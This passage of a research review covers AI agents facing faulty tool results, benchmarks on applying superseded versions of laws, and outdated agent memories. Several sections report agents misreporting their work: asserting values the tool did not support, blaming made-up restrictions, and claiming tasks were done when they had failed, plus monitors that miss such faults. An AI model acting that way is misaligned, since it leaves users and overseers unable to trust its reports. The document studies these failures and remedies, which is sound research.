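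Files that can't be opened for lack of permission and tables with missing rows may differ in other ways, so Kaynar and colleagues also varied only the reply at the same point in the same tasks. The fabrication rate was 35.2% when the reply contained misleading partial data, 19.8% when it was empty but valid, and 16.0% when it was a refusal. The weakest model's rates differed little, at 37% with partial data and 33% with a refusal.

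The agents rarely questioned the data. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned incomplete or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives them and bases its answer on them. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for the sales example, since the agent invented nothing and its arithmetic was right. The crane agent makes the same kind of mistake, although its comparison of 12.5 with 20 is correct.

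When Kaynar and colleagues had the agents act without first writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. This doesn't contradict Kraishan's result, because Kraishan compared models that also differ in their training, while Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from the same model.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the error message. The study used 1,024 questions about fictional company records, and the tool never returned a usable value. The main measure was the share of dishonest replies, in which the model asserted a value the tool result did not support or blamed a made-up restriction. With the study's standard instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest replies when the result had the status "error". The share was 45.3% when the status was "ok" but the value read "[REDACTED]", and 18.6%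 when the status was "ok" but the value was outdated or expired.

One extra sentence, which required the model to state whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED before answering, cut dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87%. Kaynar and colleagues had less success with an instruction to report when data was unavailable and never make up a value. It lowered fabrication from about 15% to 6% when permission was refused, but the rate rose from 38% to 40% when data was incomplete.

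The difference probably arises because a redacted value is plainly unusable once the model has to classify it, whereas half a sales table looks complete.

A second model that monitored the agents had the same limit. Kaynar and colleagues combined it with checks in ordinary code, and together they raised correct answers overall from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. With incomplete data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor acted only after an error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete data. The code also checked whether the numbers in an answer came from the tool results, but a total calculated from half the rows passes that check.

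### Why most runs in another study ended well

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* appears to show the opposite. The researchers took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They replaced one important tool result with a faulty one and let the agent continue with tools that worked. The experiment included 3,175 altered runs with three models, and 87.5% of the judged runs still ended with the correct answer. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71 to 78%.

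| Study | Would a later call return correct data? | What the researchers measured | Result when there was no error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Yes | Whether the agent treated the value as a problem | 58.8% did |
| Kaynar and colleagues, incomplete data | Not the same call, but another route existed | The final answer | 39.5% correct, 38.3% fabricated |
| Sethi and colleagues | No | Whether the reply was honest | Up to 45.3% dishonest |
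| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | Yes | The final answer | 87.5% correct, including runs with obvious faults |

The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, 54.8% of runs reached the right answer without the agent acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Under Kraishan's measure, those agents would count as having missed the fault. Agents usually noticed missing or clearly irrelevant evidence, but they did not usually notice wrong evidence that was fluently written. This is consistent with the other studies.

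The choice of runs also favoured recovery, because every altered run came from a question that the agent had already answered correctly. By contrast, Kaynar and colleagues included tasks whether or not the agent could do them when there was no fault.

The greatest difference is probably the evidence available to the agent after the fault. An agent working on a HotpotQA question could search again and get a correct result that contradicted the false one. It may also have known the answer from training, since the questions concern public facts. Sethi and colleagues prevented both by returning the same unusable result to every repeated call and using fictional records.

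A changed unit gives the agent even fewer clues that something is wrong. Unlike the faulty results in any of these studies, the number comes from a working tool and is correct in the new unit. If the crane agent asks the weather service again, it gets 12.5 again, and it can't check that number against its training, which contains nothing about this morning's wind.

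## Amended laws and the version that governs a case

Unlike a replaced web service, the old text of an amended statute usually still applies to what happened while it was in force, so courts may need it for many years. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared the law cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions, some of them from the 1930s, with the law as it stood on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited provision had since changed or disappeared.

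An agent that always uses the newest text will get some of these cases wrong. In 2014, Thailand's Supreme Court rejected a woman's claim to her late sister's old-age payment from the social security fund. The sister had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, but the court refused the claim because the law did not list siblings among the relatives who could receive the payment. The 2015 text includes siblings, so a model that applies today's law to her case would award her the money.

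### From an amendment to the text in force

A statute or amendment takes effect on its commencement date, which is often later than its publication date, so the newest published text may not be law yet.

An amending act rarely reprints the whole statute. It usually gives instructions, such as to insert certain words after a certain number, and someone has to apply them to the old text to produce the consolidated text. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (Silber, 2023) stresses that consolidation must apply the changes to the letter, without interpreting them.

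Two versions of a law may differ very little. *VersionRAG* (2025), a paper on searching documents that exist in several versions, compares one part of the UK's Localism Act 2011 as it stood in November 2012 and in May 2022. Each file is over 100 kilobytes, and the enacted text differs in only one place, where dots replace a short provision that a later act removed. A note beside the dots gives the date and the name of that act. If an agent's software strips out such notes, the agent loses the clearest sign of when each text applied.

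Under the principle of non-retroactivity, the law in force at the time of the events applies. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the exceptions in China, where a Civil Code replaced several older statutes on 1 January 2021. The Code can apply to earlier events if it better protects people's lawful rights or if the old law had no rule on the point. Transitional rules cover matters that began before that date and continued after it. For example, if two companies signed a contract in 2019 and still had to perform it in 2021, the Code governs a dispute about the 2021 performance, while the old law normally governs a dispute about what happened in 2019.

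### An emailed objection and a blood sample

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study from the Technical University of Munich, tested models on German cases in which the answer depends on which version of the law applies.

In one case, a tenant receives notice of termination on 10 February 2025. He can't find another home, and on 20 February he emails the landlord an objection on grounds of hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it is not a hand-signed letter.

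Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the German Civil Code required such an objection to be in written form, which means with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025 it has required only text form, a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it. An email meets this requirement. The tenant made his declaration on 20 February 2025, so the new version governs and his objection is valid. The same email sent on 20 December 2024 would have been invalid.

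The change came from the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act, according to the legal publisher Haufe. The tenants' association Deutscher Mieterbund (2025) lists other changes to tenancy law from the same day, including a switch from written form to text form for long-term commercial leases. An agent that finds one of these amendments therefore has reason to look for others.

In another case, a police officer stops a driver on 3 March 2017. The driver smells strongly of alcohol and slurs his speech, and the officer orders a blood sample. A judge is available, but the officer chooses not to ask for an order because he believes he can decide for himself.

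Section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure governs blood samples. In March 2017, only a judge could order one, unless waiting for a judge would endanger the investigation. The judge was available, so the exception did not apply and the officer's order was unlawful. An amendment that took effect on 24 August 2017 lets the police order a sample for certain traffic offences, including drunk driving, even without urgency. The officer's order would have been lawful under the current text.

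A model gets the tenant's case wrong if it has only the old text of section 574b, and the driver's case wrong if it has only the current text of section 81a.

### Memory, web search and a dated archive

The Munich benchmark contains 312 questions. Of these, 115 resemble the tenant's case and depend on an amendment from after November 2024, and 113 resemble the driver's case and depend on an older version of the law. The remaining 84 also depend on older law, but combine several provisions. In one of them, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company 1.2 million euros. At that time, the law capped the auditor's liability at 1 million, so the company can recover only that much. Under today's cap of 1.5 million, it could recover the full amount.

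Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions from successive versions of six statutes, and legal experts accepted 312. They rejected many because the amendment was only editorial or because both versions led to the same result. (The blood-sample question calls 3 March 2017 a Tuesday. It was a Friday, though this doesn't affect the answer.)

Each of the five models answered one of two sets of questions. ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered those on recent amendments, because their knowledge cutoffs came before those amendments, and three newer models answered those on older law. Each model worked in four settings: from memory, with web search, and with two methods of retrieving statutes from an archive filtered by date. In one method, the model picked provisions from the statute's table of contents, and in the other, software searched for passages similar to the question. The table gives the percentage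 of answers that earned full marks for their legal conclusion.

| Questions | Model | Memory alone | Web search | Date filter, table of contents | Date filter, similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendment | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Recent amendment | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3 | 63.5 | 83.5 | 87.0 |
| Older law, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
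| Older law, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 | 63.7 | 81.4 | 78.8 |
| Older law, one provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 44.2 | 50.4 |
| Older law, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 57.1 |
| Older law, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.2 | 64.3 | 78.6 | 73.8 |
| Older law, several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 45.2 | 39.3 |

These figures overstate the models' performance, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer and a guess is right half the time. Answering from memory, neither ChatGPT-5.1 nor Claude Sonnet 3.7 earned full marks for its legal reasoning on any of the 115 questions. With the date filter, both earned full marks on about half.

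However, the memory setting was harsher than it needed to be. The prompt told the models to rely only on the legal texts supplied, though none were, and to refuse if they had too little information. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 single-provision questions and got 45% of the others right. Those refusals do less harm than confident answers from the wrong version of the law.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers. A legal expert independently graded 192 of them and mostly agreed with it, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the large differences between answers from memory and answers using the dated archive.

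Web search helped Claude Opus 4.5 a great deal but did not help ChatGPT-5.2. With web search, the models scored about 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions about events since October 2014 than on questions about earlier ones. Prior and colleagues suggest this is because search engines favour current pages and so return the current statute. In the other settings they found no statistically clear difference between older and newer events, and they describe their evidence for a recency bias in the models themselves as mixed.

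### How the date filter works and where it can fail

The archive stores every version of a provision with the dates on which it began and ceased to apply. Before any search takes place, a text pattern extracts the date of the events from the question, and the filter keeps a version only if

start date ≤ date of the events ≤ end date

For section 81a, the old version ends on 23 August 2017 and the new one starts on 24 August. The driver's date is 3 March 2017, so the filter allows only the old version. The model names the relevant statute, the search selects provisions from it, and the model receives their full text. The model can't choose the current text by mistake, because that text is not among the results. When Prior and colleagues removed the filter for some of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially.

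A text pattern can find a date but can't determine which date matters legally. Suppose the tenant had received his notice on 20 December 2024 and emailed his objection on 10 January 2025. The law in force on the day he objected governs the form of the objection, so the email is valid. A pattern that takes the first date in the question would retrieve the old rule and lead the model to the opposite answer. If the question gives the time only as "last spring", the pattern finds no date.

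In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model to extract the date, which should cope better with such wording. Their archive covers 16 Chinese statutes, and the filter keeps every version whose period of validity overlaps with the time in the question. A year alone may not be enough to identify a single version. For a question about a blood sample in "2017", the filter would keep both versions of section 81a. The agent also has to consider the date when it searches, but Fan and colleagues found that existing search agents rarely include one in their queries.

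Exceptions to non-retroactivity are harder to handle. If the filter uses the date of the 2019 contract, it removes the Civil Code from the results, so the model can't find the right law for a dispute about performance in 2021. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that filtering by date isn't enough to determine the governing version, because someone must first decide which event counts and whether an exception applies. An agent can reduce the risk by also retrieving the transitional rules without a date filter, and by keeping both versions of the law when the decisive date is in doubt.

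The archive may also have gaps. Germany has no official, machine-readable archive of past consolidated statutes, so Prior and colleagues used buzer.de, a private website. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) points out that amendment records are seldom complete and that a missing entry makes a replaced text look current. This can mislead models that grade answers as well as those that write them.

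A complete archive helps little if the search misses the relevant section. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 openly available models a search tool for Thai law and scored their answers out of 10. The tool found the sections used in the court's decision 40% of the time when it searched current law, and 48% of the time when it searched the law in force on the date of the decision. Searching the historical law instead of current law raised scores by 0.11 points where the law had since been amended and by 0.47 where it had been repealed. When the researchers supplied the right sections directly, using the historical text instead of the current text raised scores by 0.25 and 0.79 points, respectively. Models that rarely used the search tool gained nothing from access to the historical law.

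Amendments that changed a rule lowered scores by 0.45 points on average, while those that changed only the wording did not lower them at all. One rewording replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a rule on dividing property after a divorce, and the answer stayed the same. An amendment to the Bankruptcy Act looks just as minor, but it changed the answer in the case at hand. A sentence that had protected honest buyers from the effects of "the two preceding sections" now protects them only from those of "Section 115", so they are no longer protected from the effects of section 114.

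A model may also ignore the text it receives. *BLT* (2023), a test of basic legal tasks, gave models a slightly amended provision and asked for its text. In 17 of 1,000 attempts, Claude 2.1 returned the original wording, presumably from training. The rate is low and the model is now very old, but a date filter does not prevent this error.

### Consolidating a statute from its amendments

Where nobody has published a law's old versions, an agent could try to build them by applying each amending act to the text before it. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on this task with 908 pairs of amendments and laws from four major German codes. The output was 93 to 99% similar to the correct text, but it matched exactly in only 50.3% of cases with a single amendment and 20.5% of cases with a chain of amendments.

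Neither measure shows how often the output misstated the law. Exact matching counts a misplaced comma as a failure, so some of the failures were probably harmless. But similarity is too lenient, because changing a few words can change a right, as the Thai bankruptcy amendment did. Legal experts who examined the German output found non-trivial errors, and the researchers recommend treating such texts as drafts for a person to check.

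The lower figure for chains is roughly what one would expect if errors accumulate. Two steps that each succeed half the time both succeed in a quarter of cases. An error in one version also carries into every later version built on it. An archive made this way can have the right dates on the wrong text, and a date filter will then select that text without warning.

### Chinese judgments before and after the Civil Code

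Huang and colleagues tested whether models choose the right version of the law when nobody filters it for them. Their benchmark, TALD-Bench, contains 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The court applied the Civil Code in half of them and one of the older statutes in the rest. Models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims but not the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that apply. The provisions the court cited served as the correct answers.

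The score for a case is

provisions named in the right version ÷ provisions that the model or the court selected

Suppose the court applied two provisions of the old Contract Law. A model that cites one correctly but gives the other in its Civil Code version scores 1/2. If it also adds an irrelevant provision, it scores 1/3.

The researchers ran nine models on four random samples, with 100 cases from each half in every sample. All nine scored above 0.70 on cases governed by the new law and below 0.25 on those governed by the old law. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.820 and 0.014, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.843 and 0.135, and GPT-5.4 0.701 and 0.237. Weighted by case, 69% to 94% of each model's errors came from citing the Civil Code where an older statute applied. The opposite error made up at most 14%.

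An even split between cases under the old law and cases under the new law makes this weakness easy to see. If nearly all the cases fell under the Code, a model that always cited the Code would look competent. Other legal benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the problem, since Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 and found none that grades models on whether they use the right version of the law.

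Newer models do better on old law but still favour the Code. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.410 on old-law cases at medium reasoning effort, compared with 0.682 on new-law cases. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.323 and 0.717 at its highest effort.

The same preference appears in answers to questions about Korean law. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) describes a change in the law and asks models which combination of act and trial dates would lead to a given result. GPT-5, at low reasoning effort, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly when the old rule governed and 74.7% when the new one did. But only 8 of the 100 questions concern amended statutes. The rest concern constitutional rulings and changes in precedent, where the timing rules can differ.

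### Whether missing knowledge is the cause

Huang and colleagues tested whether models fail on old-law cases because they don't know the old law, using two sets of two-option multiple-choice questions. In the first set, 50 questions gave the text of a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or the earlier statute. One provision let a dead child's descendants inherit in the child's place. The Code extended this to the children of a dead brother or sister, so the version without them comes from the old Succession Law. The models got 88 to 100% of these questions right. The second set had 16 questions about which law applies in a described situation, such as a contract performed after the Code took effect. All the models scored above 80%.

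The researchers conclude that the models fail to use what they know, and that missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause. To test this, they added either a weak or a strong hint to the instructions. The weak hint only told the model to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity. The strong hint also summarised non-retroactivity and its exceptions. The table gives scores on old-law cases.

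| Model and mode | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 0.082 | 0.444 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.164 |

The weak hint is the best evidence for the researchers' conclusion. It contains no rule, date or old provision, so a model that improves from 0.082 to 0.444 with it must already have known much of the law it needed. The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence because there are only 16 questions, a guess is right half the time, and the main task requires recalling an old provision, which is harder than recognising one.

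*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that difference can be. When models were given a Chinese statute and a date and had to name the version in force, the best scored about 61%. When the question named a version and asked only whether it was in force on that date, the best models got about 93% right. In 85% of the errors on the first task, on average, the model named the right statute but gave the wrong version label or none.

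This doesn't refute Huang and colleagues, because the labels in *LexKairos* distinguish successive amendments of one statute, such as the 2009 amendment of the Arbitration Law. In TALD-Bench a model mostly has to choose between the Civil Code and a well-known predecessor with a different name. But the result suggests that good recognition scores are weak evidence of what a model can recall. Fan and colleagues found a related weakness when they asked models to recite statutes as they stood in different years. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on earlier and later ones.

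Missing knowledge may therefore explain some of the errors that remain after a hint. Even with the strong hint, no model in the table scored much above 0.5 on old law, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved little. But most of the reasoning models seem to score low without a hint mainly because they don't take the date into account at all.

General reasoning ability did not predict which models would avoid this failure. Without a hint, the rank correlation between old-law scores and three well-known tests of science, academic knowledge and programming was 0.15 to 0.19, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With the strong hint, it rose to between 0.46 and 0.76. These figures rest on 10 to 13 model configurations, several of them different settings of the same model. With so few, the true value behind a correlation of 0.15 could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6, so the link may be stronger than it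 looks.

More reasoning effort also helped unevenly. In the Chinese test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.014 and 0.026 on old-law cases without a hint, whatever the effort level. In the Korean test, GPT-5's accuracy under the old rule rose from 5.3% at minimal effort to 50.0% at medium effort. The Korean questions included the fact that the law had changed, while in the Chinese test the model had to infer this from the dates. Reasoning probably helps more once something has alerted the model to the change.

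A hint is easy to add to an agent's instructions, but Huang and colleagues compared the hints only on old-law cases. The strong hint is an instruction to consider whether the old law applies, so some of the gain may come from the model choosing older statutes more often in general. Anyone who wants to use such a hint should also test it on cases like the German tenant's, where the new rule governs and an agent biased towards old law would reject a valid email.

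## Agent memories and saved procedures that have gone out of date

When an agent writes a note, it can't know how long the note will stay true, so the note usually has no end date, unlike an entry in a dated archive of statutes. These notes, which may hold facts, records of past runs or saved procedures, let the agent skip work it has already done, including the lookup that would have revealed a change.

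### Why a search returns the old note

Most memory software finds notes by their similarity to the question. It converts the question and every note into lists of numbers, and texts with similar wording or meaning get similar numbers. It then gives the model the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's. This comparison does not measure whether a note is still true.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) describes a store that contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, from a later date, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A question about Sagan's current team matches both about equally well, since it names Sagan but neither team. Murshed tested this with 468 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, taken from the public database Wikidata. The software ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions.

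Sorting the two closest notes by date raised the share of questions for which the current version came first from 46.4% to 92.5%. But the old version was still in the results, and one of the two models that read them gave worse answers than it had with the unsorted results. Overwriting the old note avoids this if the software can recognise that two notes describe the same fact. A method that looked for exact names put the current version first for 97.2% of questions when every note gave the full name, but for only 16.9% when later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Matching similar spellings raised the share with short forms to 71.4%.

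### When the new evidence is already in memory

A newer note can make an older one untenable without openly contradicting it. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit conflict. It occurs when a new remark, given ordinary knowledge of the world, makes an older belief untenable, and nothing said since the older remark has explicitly denied or corrected that belief. Sometimes both remarks concern the same attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In harder cases they concern different things, as when a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant has to work out that the cycling has stopped.

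The benchmark contains 400 such conflicts, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens, with three questions about each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly overall.

| What the question tests | Example | Same attribute | Different attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the outdated belief | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Rejecting a question that presupposes it | The user cycles daily, so can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
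| Changing behaviour | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |

When asked directly, the model usually said that the cycling had stopped, but it often went along with a question that assumed it was still going on. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7% overall. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones have probably closed some of the gap. Some conflicts also require a bold inference. In one of the paper's examples, a user who lived in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the model is expected to conclude that the user has moved. The user could be on holiday, so an assistant might reasonably ask first.

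Often, the problem was using the new evidence after finding it. LightMem, a memory program, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the questions that named or presupposed the old belief, although it usually ranked the old remark first. When new remarks arrived, LightMem's search found the old entry in 60.5% of cases, but the program judged that only 3.3% of those entries needed an update.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that makes this judgement when it stores a remark. It looks for older notes that the remark might affect, including notes on related subjects, and marks each as current, replaced, stale or unresolved. With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but scores for changing behaviour remained low, at 32% and 43% for the two kinds of conflict.

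Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, suggest one reason. An answer can depend on an old fact without stating it, as when an assistant plans a weekend around Seattle for a user who has moved to Austin. A checker that verifies only the statements in the draft may find nothing wrong. Their program goes through everything that has changed about the user and checks whether the draft fits each new value. It scored 73.6% on the same benchmark, compared with 68.6% for their previous version and 69.2% for a control with the same evidence and number of model calls. A newer model wrote the answers, so these scores are weak evidence of how the method compares with CUPMem.

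Deleting all old notes is simpler, but it also removes the ones that are still correct. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that leaves a team of agents and returns after the others have made changes, such as booking a different hotel in a shared travel plan. The method compares each of the agent's notes with a log of what changed while it was away. In one test, it kept 93 to 98% of the valid information, depending on the model, and rejected over 98% of the invalid information. Yet with two of the three models, an agent that started with an empty memory gave correct answers slightly more often, so the notes were often not needed for that test. The method also depends on the log, so if the hotel cancelled the booking and nobody recorded it, the agent would still trust its old note.

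### A payment to the wrong person

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) studies what happens when no new information reaches the agent. In its example, a user asks an agent to repay a friend for dinner through the payment app Venmo and gives a phone number. The agent looks up the number in the contacts, finds the matching Venmo account, sends the money and saves the account in its memory. Later, the number passes to a different contact. When the user makes the same request again, the agent finds the saved account, skips the lookup and pays the old account.

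Memory programs usually revise their notes when they receive new information, such as a statement, a correction or a new version number. Here, the contacts database changed but nothing was written to the agent's memory, so no update rule ran. Comparing the notes with one another wouldn't reveal the change, because they all predate it and agree.

The consequences of an outdated note depend on what the agent does with it. If the agent gives the user an outdated song title, the user can still check it, but a payment or text message sent to the wrong person may be impossible to take back.

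### What a derivation certificate records

Ren and Zhang's remedy is to save the reasons for an answer along with the answer. Each note contains the original request, the answer or the target of the action, and a derivation certificate. The certificate is a list of read-only queries, f₁ to fᵣ, with the values v₁ to vᵣ that they returned when the agent wrote the note. Before reusing the note, the harness runs the queries again on the current data W and accepts the note only if

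f₁(W) = v₁, f₂(W) = v₂, …, fᵣ(W) = vᵣ

For the payment, the query looks up the phone number in the contacts, and the saved values include the contact's ID and email address. If the number now belongs to someone else, the lookup returns a different ID, so the harness rejects the note and the agent works out the recipient again. Ordinary code compares the values without calling the model. The certificate covers only whom to pay, so the agent still has to send each new payment.

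The query depends on the kind of answer. If the answer came from a text file, the certificate stores a hash, a short code computed from the text, so any edit changes it. For the most-played song in a collection, the certificate stores the list of songs and the play counts of the top three. This avoids reading every count but can miss changes below the top three. In 18 test tasks where an item moved from below the stored ranks to the top, these short certificates missed the change every time. Certificates that covered the whole collection caught all 18 changes but needed an average of 27.6 read calls instead of 8.8.

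### The same tasks with and without a change

To measure the effect of silent changes, Ren and Zhang built 787 tasks in simulated apps for everyday uses such as payments, music and email. An agent attempted each task six times. In one condition the data stayed the same, and in the other the researchers altered the database after the third attempt so that the correct answer or target changed. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B on attempts four to six at 700 of the tasks, nearly all of which had hand-written rules for building certificates. The cost index adds one unit for each app call, five for each model call and one for every thousand tokens.

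| Agent | Success, no change | Success after a change | Cost per success, no change | Cost per success after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | 206.7 | 219.3 |
| Notes found by similarity | 83.4% | 18.4% | 82.8 | 379.1 |
| Notes with certificates | 80.7% | 70.6% | 86.8 | 162.9 |

Comparing runs with and without the data change separates the effect of the change from the effect of practice. When the data changed, the success rate of the agent with ordinary notes fell 60.0 points, from 78.4% in the first three attempts to 18.4% in the last three. When nothing changed, it rose 4.8 points. The change therefore lowered this agent's success rate by 64.8 points. By the same calculation, it lowered the rate by 9.7 points for the agent with certificates and 2.8 points for the agent without memory.

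The agent with ordinary notes submitted its saved answer in all 1,260 cases where that answer had become wrong. On the 283 tasks that consisted only of actions, it acted on the wrong target, for example by misdirecting a payment or message, in 143 of 849 attempts after the change. The agent with certificates and the agent without memory did so once each. Yet the agent with ordinary notes completed 43.3% of these attempts correctly, compared with 40.6% for the agent with certificates and 37.1% for the one without memory, so it would have ranked first if the agents were judged only by completed tasks.

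A check that reacted to every change in the database would reject many valid notes. The certificates never rejected a valid note in 3,271 checks after unrelated changes.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the same researchers designed both the changes and the rules for building certificates. In a fairer test, the model wrote its own checks for 87 tasks of unfamiliar types. After the change, those checks rejected 34 of 37 invalid notes. The agent succeeded in 55.9% of attempts, about the same as without memory (55.2%) and more often than with ordinary notes (36.8%).

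Repeating the same request six times might also seem unrealistic, so Ren and Zhang put notes on 56 tasks into one shared memory and reworded the requests. With ordinary notes, the success rate was 91.7% when nothing had changed and 25.6% after a change. With certificates, the rates were 88.1% and 79.8%.

A certificate can detect a change only in something it rechecks. Suppose the crane agent has saved a note that the weather service reports wind speed in knots. If the company changes the unit but leaves the tool's description as it was, rereading the description won't reveal the change. The agent would need a query whose result depends on the unit, such as the wind speed on a past date, and this works only if the company has also converted its archive.

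### When experience makes an agent worse

A saved procedure can be wrong even when every fact in it about the user is right. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Experience Rot* with six models and small calendar, task and mail services. An agent first completed a task, such as scheduling an event with two participants in the `attendees` field. The service then renamed the field to `guests`, and the agent had to schedule another event. One agent used `attendees` again. The service accepted the call but ignored the unknown field and stored an event without participants. The agent then told the user that the event was scheduled.

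In other tests, a number's meaning changed but its range did not. For instance, priority 1 went from highest to lowest. When the documentation gave only the range, 1 to 4, agents without experience had to guess and succeeded in 63% of tasks. Agents whose earlier task had used the current version always succeeded, because they had learned what the numbers meant from the earlier request. Those whose earlier task had used the other version succeeded in only 23%.

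When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded in 88 to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26 to 49%. The 49% is for changes that were not silent, since they were visible in the tool schema, where the new version listed `guests`. Experienced agents searched the documentation before their first write in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, they reported that the task was done.

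The harm from outdated experience depended on the form of the memory. In tasks that required information from the earlier session, outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when the earlier conversation was still in the context, 30 with a saved script and note, 27 with a memory file, and 20 with notes retrieved by similarity. Success with outdated experience also fell with more practice, from 46% after one earlier task of the same kind to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

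Xu and colleagues then tried several additions to the final task, all with outdated experience in the conversation.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | Not tested |
| Order to read the documentation, in the agent's standing instructions | 29% | Not tested |
| The same order, next to the request | 99% | 25% |
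| Order to read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |
| Service returns the stored object after every write | 79% | Not tested |

Putting the order in the standing instructions did harm because agents followed it during the earlier task and then relied on what they had read at that time. Putting it next to the request worked if the documentation contained the answer. Reading back the result helped whether or not the documentation was complete, but it took 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 without, compared with about 3 for an agent with valid experience.

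Reading back the stored state worked partly because these services displayed it in words, such as "Highest". If a service had returned the number 1, an agent that remembered the old scale would not have noticed the error. The check also happens after the action, so an agent can still fix an event created without participants, but it would discover a misdirected payment only after the money had been sent.

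The experiment may also explain why earlier studies missed the effect. When the researchers wrote the earlier task and included a step that read back the result, agents copied that step and succeeded in 88% of tasks after a change, compared with 46% when the agents had done the earlier task themselves.

### Notes that outweigh what the agent can see

Outdated notes can harm an agent's performance even when it can see the current facts. In *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), agents crossed a grid of 64 squares, some of them ice and some deadly holes. The agent could see the whole current grid but also had a saved note on each square. In the main test, about 14% of the notes were wrong because ice and holes had swapped places. GPT-4o died in 74.4% of runs with the notes and 28.0% without them. The effect was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (49.6% and 30.0%) and for Qwen3.6 (12.0% and 8.0%).

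When GPT-4o first compared the notes with the grid and removed those that disagreed, its death rate fell to 31.6%. Removing exactly the right notes brought no further measurable gain in success, so the remaining failures probably came from poor route choices. These results are for a grid described in text. When the models saw the grid as an image, some could hardly tell which notes were wrong, and filtering did not help consistently. The grid already showed everything the models needed, so the notes could add nothing useful, and the experiment measures the harm of a stale memory but not its benefits.

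### The price of checking

In Ren and Zhang's tests where nothing changed, agents with ordinary notes used 124 fewer units of resources per success than agents with no memory. Adding certificates reduced that difference by only 4 units. The certificate check uses few resources because it needs a few read calls and no model calls, whereas in Xu and colleagues' test the model itself had to read back the result.

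Ren and Zhang give a rule for when a check is worth making. Let V be the cost of the check, S the cost of solving the task from scratch, R the cost of reusing a note, and p the chance that the note is still valid. Checking costs less than starting from scratch if

V < p(S − R)

If V is 6, S is 100 and R is 5, checking pays as long as the note has more than about a 6% chance of being valid. Whether checking is also better than simply trusting the note depends on L, the damage from using a stale one. From the same costs, checking wins if

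V < (1 − p)(L − S + R)
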